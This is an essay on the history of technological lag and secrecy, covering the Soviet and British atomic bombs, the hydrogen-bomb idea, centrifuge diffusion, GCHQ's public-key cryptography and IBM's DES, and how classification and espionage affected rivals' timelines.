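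A small team of British chemists in Canada had worked out how to extract plutonium from spent fuel, using only 20 milligrams of plutonium, about enough to cover a pinhead. Hinton had to use their results to design a factory that could fail because of one wrong calculation and would be too radioactive for anyone to enter for repairs.

A pilot plant in Canada was supposed to confirm the process first, but it was a year late. It could run only when the Canadians supplied enough irradiated uranium, and their reactor was having difficulties too. Overall, Hinton was getting research results six to twelve months later than planned. So the knowledge Britain lacked was how to build the factories, and its chemists needed plutonium to obtain it.

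The Americans had built and run such plants during the war and could have answered many of Hinton's questions, but a 1946 law forbade them to share nuclear information even with allies. American secrecy therefore quite possibly delayed Britain, through M rather than L, though it is hard to say by how much. The wartime American plants used a different extraction process, whose drawbacks the British wanted to avoid, and Hinton met his deadline despite the late results. With American blueprints he might have set an earlier deadline, but he would still have had to build the reactor, which took three years, and then run it long enough to make plutonium.

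The Soviet Union went from decision to test about 20 months faster than Britain, despite weaker industry and a worse uranium shortage, probably partly because it gave the bomb higher priority. Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Britain might have saved some of those months by putting as much of its economy into the bomb. But the Soviet Union still needed four years, even though it already had the design and used hundreds of thousands of workers, so low priority cannot account for most of the British delay.

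### Few tests, each of them expensive

A state that has made its first fissile material must decide whether to use some of it in a test. The United States had made four nuclear devices by August 1945 and used one of them at Trinity. Britain had even less to spare. Gowing writes that its huge industrial effort had at first produced just two lumps of plutonium, which one man could carry by hand. The test used one, leaving Penney's team with one for another try if it failed.

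A test also takes a long time to prepare. Britain was too small and crowded for one, so in November 1949 it asked the United States for the use of a test site. The Americans put off their answer, and British officials looked elsewhere. Penney went to Canada and worked out with Canadian colleagues what a permanent site would need:

- nobody living within 100 miles downwind, across a wide sector
- at least three miles between one explosion and the next, because each would contaminate the ground for about 500 yards around
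- a staff of 200 scientists, 50 technicians and 100 industrial workers for the first trial

Britain eventually chose the Monte Bello Islands, off the west coast of Australia, as its test site. The Australian government formally agreed in May 1951, 17 months before the test. The expedition took five ships and 1,500 men, which Nuclear Weapon Archive describes as barely adequate. The United States had used 242 ships and 42,000 men for two explosions at Bikini Atoll in 1946.

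Bomb designers therefore had few chances to learn from a full explosion in the early years. The plan for the Canadian site assumed one or two trials a year. The Soviet Union carried out its second test in September 1951, 25 months after its first. The pace rose once material was less scarce. Between 1949 and 1989, the Soviet Union carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk alone, about 11 a year.

Some tests save more fissile material than they use. After the Sandstone tests in the spring of 1948, the United States was able to double its small stockpile of bombs. According to *Atomic Shield*, an official history by Hewlett and Duncan, planning had begun by the summer of 1947. So even a country with working plants and several earlier explosions needed more than half a year to prepare for the tests.

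Testing added little to the British lag, however. Officials found and prepared the site while Windscale was still being built or was making its first plutonium, so B is only two months in the table. The scarcity of tests slowed later improvements more than it delayed the first bomb.

The Soviet Union also had more reason to test because it lacked enriched uranium. The United States had trusted its simpler uranium design without a full test, but the plutonium design was more complicated.

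### How centrifuges weakened the material barrier

Making fissile material took a large industry in the 1940s, but it may not today. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build a basic uranium centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

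Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The largest enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost about $8 billion in 2012 dollars, by Wellerstein's conversion. That plant had a far greater capacity, so the cost per bomb has evidently fallen a great deal, though by less than four-hundredfold.

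According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He explains that ordinary engineering and manufacturing kept improving while the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same for decades, until the barrier disappeared over the 1970s and 1980s. M in the formula can therefore shrink even if no secrets about bombs or enrichment plants leak.

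This came too late to affect the Soviet and British lags, and it did not help every state equally. Kemp says a government still has to know how to run a research and development programme. Domestic politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have held back Libya, and possibly Iraq.

A country with working centrifuges still has to build a bomb, and most countries that could build one have not. Kemp thinks this is largely because they face no pressing security threat and would rather keep good relations with the United States and other countries. If he is right, the small number of nuclear-armed states is weak evidence that fissile material is still hard to make. If a state built its first bomb today, most of the lag since 1945 would be time before it decided to start.

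## When the missing piece was an idea: the hydrogen bomb and secret cryptography

A shortage of material explains most of the Soviet and British delays, but a state with plenty of plutonium can still be delayed if nobody there has had the right idea. The length of that delay depends partly on how hard the idea is to find. A fission bomb turned out to be fairly easy to design, at least on paper, while the hydrogen bomb was much harder.

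### A bomb design from public sources

In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried about which country, the "Nth", would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, bases its account of the project on heavily censored records.

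A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team could read anything in print and ask the laboratory for computing help. The committee overseeing the work communicated with them only in writing, so that its members' facial expressions couldn't reveal that a guess was right.

They could have designed a Hiroshima-type uranium bomb much sooner, but they chose plutonium because it offered more room for later improvement and was the more interesting problem. They had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them only after their last briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion roughly the size of Hiroshima's.

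In the formula for the lag, L was under two years for the first design, without spies or foreign help. Britain needed 67 months to get enough plutonium, so a British team that started with only a good library could have had a design long before it had the plutonium.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, recalls that the experiment's report drew wide attention in 2003 because it concluded that bomb design had essentially no secrets left. The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore had picked these three from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors.

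They also never built anything, because the rules excluded engineering and fabrication, where much of the tacit knowledge lies. Frank said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. The imaginary country would also have needed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, and several hundred people to run them.

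Dobson and Selden thought their fission design was credible without a test. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

### The idea behind the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The first one exploded with the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT, several hundred times as much as Trinity.

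From 1942 to 1950 the physicist Edward Teller pursued a design in which the heat of a fission bomb would start a fusion reaction that spread through the fuel. President Truman committed the United States to a hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) report in *The H-Bomb* that within months, new calculations showed the reaction would probably die out. Just starting it would have taken a large amount of tritium, a form of hydrogen that is almost absent from nature. A reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

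In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, compressing the fuel strongly before igniting it. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952, in an explosion code-named Mike.

The new idea also saved material, because it did not need large amounts of tritium. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) reports that the Soviet version needed about a quarter as much nuclear explosive material as the most powerful version of the design it replaced. A good idea can therefore shorten M as well as L.

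Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history that the design "came about by a series of accidents". He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Yet by 1968 four other states had tested hydrogen bombs.

| State | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after its first fission test | Years after the US hydrogen test | Months from idea to test |
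|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 | 0 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 15 May 1957 | 4.6 | 4.5 | no figure |
| China | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 | under 24 |
| France | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 | 16 |

Some of these test dates are debatable. The Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, but American experts usually don't count it because its design could not be scaled up indefinitely. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, questions the press reports of the British tests of May 1957, so the British date may be too early. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) counts an earlier Chinese test on 28 December 1966, which would shorten China's interval from 2.7 years to 2.2.

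The times in the last column are counted from the first known written record of the idea: a report by Teller and Ulam in March 1951, a Soviet memo in January 1954 and a French report in April 1967. China's figure is only an upper limit, because in the first half of 1965 its designers were still trying approaches that failed.

Once somebody had the idea, none of these four states needed more than two years to test it. They already had bomb designers and plants that made fissile material, so M and B were short. The time they took to find the idea varied far more, and France spent more than seven of its eight and a half years without it.

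### Why France took so much longer than China

France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did, but China got the hydrogen bomb first. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) blames the French government's priorities. Billaud ran Limeil, the centre that designed France's nuclear weapons, from 1962 to 1966, so he knew the work from inside but also had a reason to blame the government instead of his own laboratory.

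The defence ministry controlled the money and refused to spend any on hydrogen bomb research. France was fighting an expensive war in Algeria until 1962, and the armed forces feared that nuclear weapons would take money from conventional ones. The ministry also considered fission bombs good enough for the bombers and missiles it had planned. In July 1962 a minister mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a hydrogen test. President de Gaulle wondered whether it could be sooner, but said that these things take a lot of time.

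The French government began to support work on the hydrogen bomb only in 1966. According to Billaud and Journé, finding the missing idea then took less than two years. They do not list a shortage of material among the reasons for France's slow progress.

In December 1960, almost four years before its first atomic test, China set up a separate group to study the theory of the hydrogen bomb, so that this work would not distract the people designing the atomic bomb. The group grew to nearly 40 people. In November 1964 the minister in charge estimated that a hydrogen bomb would take another three to five years. Premier Zhou Enlai replied that five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. Two months later the ministry merged the group with the atomic bomb designers.

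The comparison changes if we count from when each state began a serious search. China took six and a half years from setting up its group to the test of June 1967. France took at most 32 months from the start of official support to its own test, the same as the interval between China's fission and hydrogen bombs. This slightly understates France's time, because some people at Limeil were already working on the problem in 1965. Still, the figures suggest that China overtook France mainly by starting early. Bethe said he could not explain China's speed, and the early start explains at least part of it.

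The number of people searching probably mattered too. By September 1967 only about twenty French scientists and engineers had worked on the hydrogen bomb. Billaud had told his superior in 1965 that only people completely free to think about the problem could make a real contribution. The outside experts at his meetings listened politely and said little.

The French programme also wasted some time after it had the idea. When the engineer Michel Carayol described the right design in April 1967, his colleagues mostly ignored it. Billaud admits that he did not react positively either, because the design looked unconventional. Managers did not put it on the test schedule until September, alongside two designs that would not have worked well.

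### Hints, spies and fallout

French and Chinese scientists knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known in 1950, but this was not enough for them to work out how to build one. Chinese researchers borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and read them all. They found only one relevant sentence, which mentioned a "brilliant idea" of Teller's without explaining it. The French knew the approximate size and weight of the American weapons at NATO bases in Europe, but could not work out how to use that information.

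France later received a much better hint. In September 1967 William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, passed on a short technical message through the French embassy in London. It confirmed Carayol's design, and within two days the French had reorganised their test programme around that design. Billaud estimates that this saved only one or two months, because a test of the design was already scheduled. He may underestimate the tip, since the managers had shown little enthusiasm for the design before it arrived. But he also says that without Carayol's work the French would have struggled to understand the message and might have taken it for a trick.

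Spying helped the Soviet Union less with the hydrogen bomb than with the fission bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed the American plutonium bomb design to Soviet intelligence, left Los Alamos in June 1946, almost five years before Teller and Ulam's idea. Bethe argued that what Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb was wrong and could only have misled Soviet scientists.

This is not quite settled. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) recalls hearing a former Soviet intelligence chief say at a 1996 conference that he had collected one of the key ideas from Fuchs in March 1948. De Geer thinks both countries had all the important pieces but were slow to put them together because Teller and his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Sakharov, were each too attached to an older design. If so, the theft still saved little time, because the Soviet breakthrough came almost six years later.

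Every open-air test also leaked information, because it scattered debris that other states could collect and study. According to History News Network, analysts can tell from the debris whether a bomb used fusion as well as fission, and whether its fissile material was uranium or plutonium. The Americans learned a good deal this way about how the first Soviet bomb worked. In 1953 a panel led by Bethe concluded from fallout that the bomb the Soviets tested that August was not a true hydrogen bomb.

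Hirsch and Mathews argue that the United States gave away its own secret in the same way, because Soviet scientists could have worked out from Mike's debris that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe agreed that this was probable, though he could not prove it. He thought three years was about the right time for the Soviet Union to study the debris and build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, had urged the government to postpone the test, and later testified that he was sure the test had helped the Russians.

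Wellerstein and Geist, however, found nothing in the Soviet documents to suggest that Soviet scientists had any insight into American designs. Even after those scientists had their own version of the idea, they were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. They also spent much of 1954 trying to scale up their older design, which would have been odd if they had already found the answer in the debris from 1952. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* quotes Sakharov's memoirs, in which he recalled that several people apparently had the idea at once. This evidence makes an independent discovery more likely and weakens Bethe's view that the idea was so accidental that others were unlikely to repeat it.

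The American Mike test may have sped up Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb even if nobody there learned anything from its debris. Herbert York, a former director of Livermore, thought it "very probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without Mike. The size of the explosion showed that there was a much better design to look for.

The evidence that the idea came from fallout is stronger for Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris the Americans gave them from the Soviet test of November 1955. But his memory of the timing is hard to accept. He thought the British then needed about three years to build their bomb, yet the British test of May 1957 came only 18 months after the Soviet one. Either the British already had part of the answer or their first real success came after May 1957.

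France made almost no use of the fallout from other countries' tests. It collected fallout on the ground, which works less well than collecting it in the air, and the Americans gave it no samples. Billaud regretted that France had not learned to analyse other countries' tests, especially China's. Meanwhile, the Americans, British and Soviets could tell from the fallout of French tests that France was stuck.

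### Two secrets that needed no scarce material

Even the hydrogen bomb needed reactors and test sites. Two discoveries in cryptography needed little more than time to think.

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it.

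The best-known system, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. It works like this with very small numbers:

- The receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3.
- To send the message "4", the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
- The receiver uses the two primes to work out a private number, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

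Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and use them to find the 7, but nobody knows a practical way to do this on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in January 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, though his scheme was impractical. His colleague Clifford Cocks described essentially the RSA system in a classified paper in 1973, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. The NSA's page *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system, but The Aperiodical, like Schneier on Security, credits Cocks. In 1974, Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* added a method very similar to the one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in the United States in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir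 and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977.

The lag was therefore about six years for the general idea, about four for RSA and two to three for Williamson's method. GCHQ kept its role officially secret until 1997, but by then the methods had been public for two decades. According to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work when they made their discovery. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* recounts that Diffie got no hint of it until the early 1980s, when the NSA's director claimed that his agency had found public-key methods first.

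The cryptographic secret lasted longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. Its work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) reveals in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that he and the other designers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

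DES mixes the secret key into a message with an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. An attacker who doesn't know the key *k* cannot undo this for one message. But if the attacker has two messages, *a* and *b*, and looks only at the difference between them, the key cancels out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker can then follow the difference through the cipher. DES scrambles it with lookup tables, but some results are more likely than others, and with enough pairs of messages the attacker can use this unevenness to work out the key.

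IBM chose the tables so that any prediction of how a table would change a difference would be right at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a prediction that must hold across 20 of them is right at most about once in a trillion tries. Shamir and Eli Biham, who later rediscovered the attack, estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

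IBM published the full cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the reasons for its design, which would have revealed the attack and weakened the American lead in cryptography. Some of the ideas appeared publicly in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, 16 years after IBM had it.

### What the lasting secrets had in common

Few outsiders were looking for either secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the US government got few responses when it invited the public to submit ciphers in May 1973. NIST's own history, *Data Encryption Standard*, mentions many expressions of interest but no cipher that met the criteria. By either account, hardly anyone outside the agencies and IBM could design a good cipher. The chance that someone would repeat a secret discovery rose as more researchers took up the subject.

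Outsiders also had little to reverse-engineer. GCHQ sold nothing based on its discovery. DES is a partial exception, because anyone could study it, and researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published tables. But the cipher contained only the defence against the attack. Many people suspected that IBM and the NSA were hiding a weakness in DES, when the secret was actually a strength.

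Nobody left GCHQ or IBM and published their cryptographic methods before outsiders found them. British scientists who came home from Los Alamos knew much of the plutonium design, which greatly helped Britain build its atomic bomb. But they had left years before anyone had the idea for the hydrogen bomb, so Britain had to get that idea another way.

Outside cryptographers such as Diffie and Hellman also had no explosion or announcement to show them that public-key cryptography was possible, so they had to think of the question as well as the answer. Soviet scientists wrote down the key idea for the hydrogen bomb 14 months after the Mike test, but they already had a large programme working on the problem. China and France knew about the same test and took more than a decade longer, because for most of that time they were barely working on it or still had no atomic bomb.

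## State programmes, classification and spies

GCHQ's cryptographers had almost no competitors looking for what they had found, but the builders of the American atomic bomb had a competitor from the start. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (Mackenzie and Spinardi) reports that Soviet intelligence learned of Western bomb research in September 1941, a month before Roosevelt approved an American programme. Stalin had known about that programme for longer than Truman had, according to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011). The programme's existence was therefore never secret from the Soviet government, though secrecy did partly protect the method for building the bomb.

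### How the secrecy worked

The American system began by controlling people. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, wrote in a report on secrecy that most of the best American scientists and engineers worked full time on classified defence research during the Second World War. The state was almost their only employer, so a bomb designer had no rival company to join.

Managers of the Manhattan Project divided the work into compartments and told people only what they needed to know for their own part. FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to the American rules, explains that a secret's chance of reaching an adversary rises in direct proportion to the number of people who know it. The chance that outsiders overhear it in conversation seems to rise with the square of that number, because everyone who knows the secret can discuss it with everyone else.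 Dividing a hundred people into ten sealed groups of ten would cut the number of pairs who could discuss it from 4,950 to 450, a reduction of more than 90 percent.

Compartments also kept the project hidden from American politicians. General Groves, who ran it, worried that Congress would discover the budget and cut it off. After the war he told a congressional hearing that his security staff had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal employees. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that this focus on leaks drew effort away from stopping Soviet spies. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching them but were hostile to each other.

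Vetting was also weak because the project needed the best physicists it could get, and a significant share of the world's best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union. Fewer than one in a thousand employees spied for the Soviets, but a disproportionate number of those who did held high positions. Compartmentalisation offers little protection against someone who works at the centre of a project, as Klaus Fuchs did.

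The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave nuclear secrecy a legal basis. For most American secrets, an official decides to classify the information and sets an end date where possible. Nuclear weapons information is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone produces it. It can also "live forever", as FAS puts it, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the programme, thought no time limit was practical. Such controls are hard to remove, and Wellerstein has warned other sciences to think carefully before adopting them.

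Even this law could not always prevent publication. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, who had worked out, partly by guesswork, how a hydrogen bomb works. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the Department of Energy went to court to stop the article and eventually lost. The case drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union also found, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, a detailed report on hydrogen bombs that officials had declassified by mistake.

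The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was effective against Britain. It ended the wartime collaboration, and the British scientists who had been at Los Alamos had already agreed to leave their written records behind, so they wrote a manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs was the most useful contributor. He remembered the work unusually well because he had been reporting it to the Soviet Union, and he had also taken some papers with him.

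The Defense Science Board later said that classification may sometimes hide information better from friends than from potential enemies. Britain did take longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, though partly because it gave the work a lower priority.

### What got out anyway

The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work. Soviet intelligence had by then been collecting reports on the project for almost four years, but Stalin ordered a crash programme only after seeing the result. Holloway thinks espionage would have helped the Soviet project more if its leaders had paid more attention to the wartime intelligence. The public demonstration therefore did more than stolen documents to end the delay before the rival starts, which is S in the formula for the lag. No security system could have hidden the demonstration, because the United States wanted Japan to see it.

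On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, the head of Princeton's physics department. The Smyth Report outlined the processes for making fissile material and the principle of the simpler uranium bomb, but left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

The government had several reasons to publish. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would easily learn most of the contents anyway. An official account would also show tens of thousands of former employees exactly what they could talk about. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, the historian Michael Gordin said Groves's rule was to release only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years.

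Information published under that rule could still save a rival a good deal of work. Groves thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought a general outline of the project would save a rival more time. Gordin considers the critics more right than wrong. The Smyth Report gave Soviet engineers a checklist of the problems they had to solve in enriching uranium, and it served as a textbook for the thousands of people drafted into the project. It also showed that both plutonium and enriched uranium had worked, so the Soviet Union could concentrate on plutonium at first and avoid the expense of pursuing both equally fast.

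Spies filled some of the gaps. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, a physicist who volunteered his services at 19, both warned Soviet intelligence that the simple uranium design would fail with plutonium and described the idea behind the design that would work. Others supplied plans of a plant at Oak Ridge, data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Gordin counts about 1,000 pages of very pertinent information.

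Gordin also said in his talk that Fuchs and Hall passed on only a basic idea, with no scales or formulas. This is hard to reconcile with Mackenzie and Spinardi's account, in which Fuchs handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. Khariton's team worked from a detailed description, so Mackenzie and Spinardi are probably closer to the truth, at least about Fuchs. The record is still incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that the historians who identified Oscar Seborer were still waiting for files that would show what he had worked on.

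The Soviet Union then kept the stolen material secret from most of its own scientists. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, let only the heads of very large laboratories and their deputies read it, after they signed a promise not to spread it. But Soviet officials translated the published Smyth Report and distributed it widely. Published information could therefore help far more people than stolen information could, even when the stolen information was better.

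### How much time the spies saved

Holloway's best-known estimate is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. It already had competent engineers and strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and its research had made considerable progress before the German invasion. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, so on this estimate the spies saved between 16 and 40 months. Without them, the Soviet Union would have been five and a half to seven and a half years behind the United States instead of four.

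Gordin doubts that spying saved much time, because Soviet scientists had to check the documents so thoroughly. Schweber and colleagues describe completely separate teams working in parallel to confirm the information. Khariton later said that his staff had to do all the same calculations and that Fuchs's material did not substantially reduce the number of experiments.

Soviet scientists had reasons to play down the help they got from espionage. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, told The New York Times that it had helped them "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge". Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, however, acknowledged to a Communist Party colleague that the intelligence provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also argues that checking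 a design is usually easier than inventing one.

In his talk, Gordin called the spies' warning about plutonium crucial. According to the Jackson Free Press's review of his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, he thinks Fuchs saved time but none of the spy data was indispensable.

How much time the stolen design saved depends on when Soviet designers could have finished their own plutonium bomb design. Making the plutonium took most of the four years in any case, so the stolen design saved little time if they would have had their own by 1949. If they would have needed until 1951, it saved two years, during which the plutonium would have sat unused.

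Gordin grants that spying "surely saved much uncertainty" even where it saved no time. Fuchs and Hall independently supplied matching information, which made it less likely that the material was an American deception. This mattered to the Soviet project's leaders, who had reason to believe they would be killed if the first test failed.

Less uncertainty can also shorten the expected lag. As an invented example, suppose a failed test would have delayed the programme by a year and the spies reduced the chance of failure from 30 percent to 5 percent. The expected lag then falls by 0.25 × 12 months, or three months, even if the successful test happened no sooner than it would have without the spies.

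Holloway's dates and Gordin's doubts are judgements by historians who know the Soviet programme well, not measurements. Holloway estimates only how much longer the Soviet Union would have taken without spies. It would still have known about Hiroshima and read the Smyth Report, so complete secrecy would presumably have delayed its bomb further. But such secrecy would have required the United States to publish nothing about the bomb and never use it.

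A delay of two or three years could have had large consequences. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter them.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American forecasts of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb ranged from two years to never. Gordin points out that forecasters had just two precedents: the United States had built a bomb in about three and a half years, and Germany had not built one. The forecasts below can be compared with the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949.

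| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate, autumn 1945 | 2.5 years | Spring 1948 | About 1.5 years too early |
| Many Los Alamos physicists | About 5 years | About 1950 | About 1 year too late |
| Groves, in his later forecasts | 20 years | About 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| CIA, 1949 | Mid-1953 | Mid-1953 | Almost 4 years too late |

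The physicists' forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb came closest. They knew that Soviet colleagues such as Lev Landau and Igor Tamm were first-rate, whereas American officers and diplomats tended to think Soviet scientists were incompetent. But the physicists also thought that building a bomb required only minor engineering. Langmuir's forecast was too early because getting uranium and building the plants to process it slowed the Soviet Union down.

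Groves was an engineer and knew how hard the industrial work had been. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need five years to do it, but he later settled on 20. Much of his confidence came from his near-monopoly of the world's known uranium ore, and he wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would not find more. The monopoly was classified, so he couldn't tell most people about it or use it to persuade his critics, who in turn couldn't challenge his main assumption.

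The CIA published a forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb just weeks before the Soviet test, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, an article on a company blog. The agency was still forecasting that date after the test. It had existed only since September 1947, and the West had no human spies inside the Soviet Union, so nobody there could tell the Americans when the project had begun. The project had begun three times, in 1940, 1943 and 1945.

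American intelligence also didn't know how much the Soviet Union had stolen. Codebreakers began to read some of the relevant Soviet messages only in 1949. If Holloway is right that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb without spies, the CIA's forecast would then have been wrong by only six months to two and a half years. Spying may therefore account for much of the forecast's actual error.

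### How long classified information stays secret

In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force, chaired by Frederick Seitz and including Edward Teller, estimated how long American military secrets last. Its summary says that classified information is unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that one year is a more reasonable assumption. Later in the report, the task force was slightly more optimistic. It guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year for vital information.

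FAS lists the ways in which a classified secret can come to an end: a rival discovers it independently, someone reveals it by accident, someone reveals it on purpose, or the government releases it. The time that classification buys is therefore

time bought = the shortest of (time to rediscovery, accidental leak, deliberate leak, official release)

A secret that is hard to discover can still be lost quickly if someone leaks it. Soviet scientists might have taken years to find the plutonium design, but spies gave it to them before the first American test. IBM's method of attacking ciphers stayed secret for 16 years because nobody leaked it and hardly anyone was looking for it.

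The task force cited no data for its figures and described them as guesses. It also argued that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen bombs, despite elaborate secrecy. That example is weaker than it looks, because China took almost 15 years from the first American hydrogen bomb, though less than three from its own first fission bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research, rejected the general claim that no secret can last very long. He cited a method of detecting submarines that the United States had developed over years and kept secret, to its great benefit in the war.

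The figures are still useful as the opinion of people who had spent their careers with such secrets. They wanted to keep classification, but thought the government could classify up to 90 percent less technical information and protect the rest better. They thought the information most worth protecting was detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which companies also try to hide from competitors. Basic research was the least worth protecting, since secrecy there slowed American scientists too. The United States had increased its lead in microwave electronics and computers after deciding in 1946 to release its wartime research. The task force added that any lead secrecy did protect would be temporary unless another advance followed.

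### What documents could not carry

Manufacturing techniques are hard to steal partly because people seldom write all of them down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that such tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They think that if all the designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

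Before the Los Alamos laboratory opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. An early plan called for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental physicists and twenty assistants. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because the practical problems were far larger than the physicists had expected.

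MacKenzie, whose book reprints the article, also describes interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

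Some of these people opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to stress judgement that comes only from testing. But laboratory members who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

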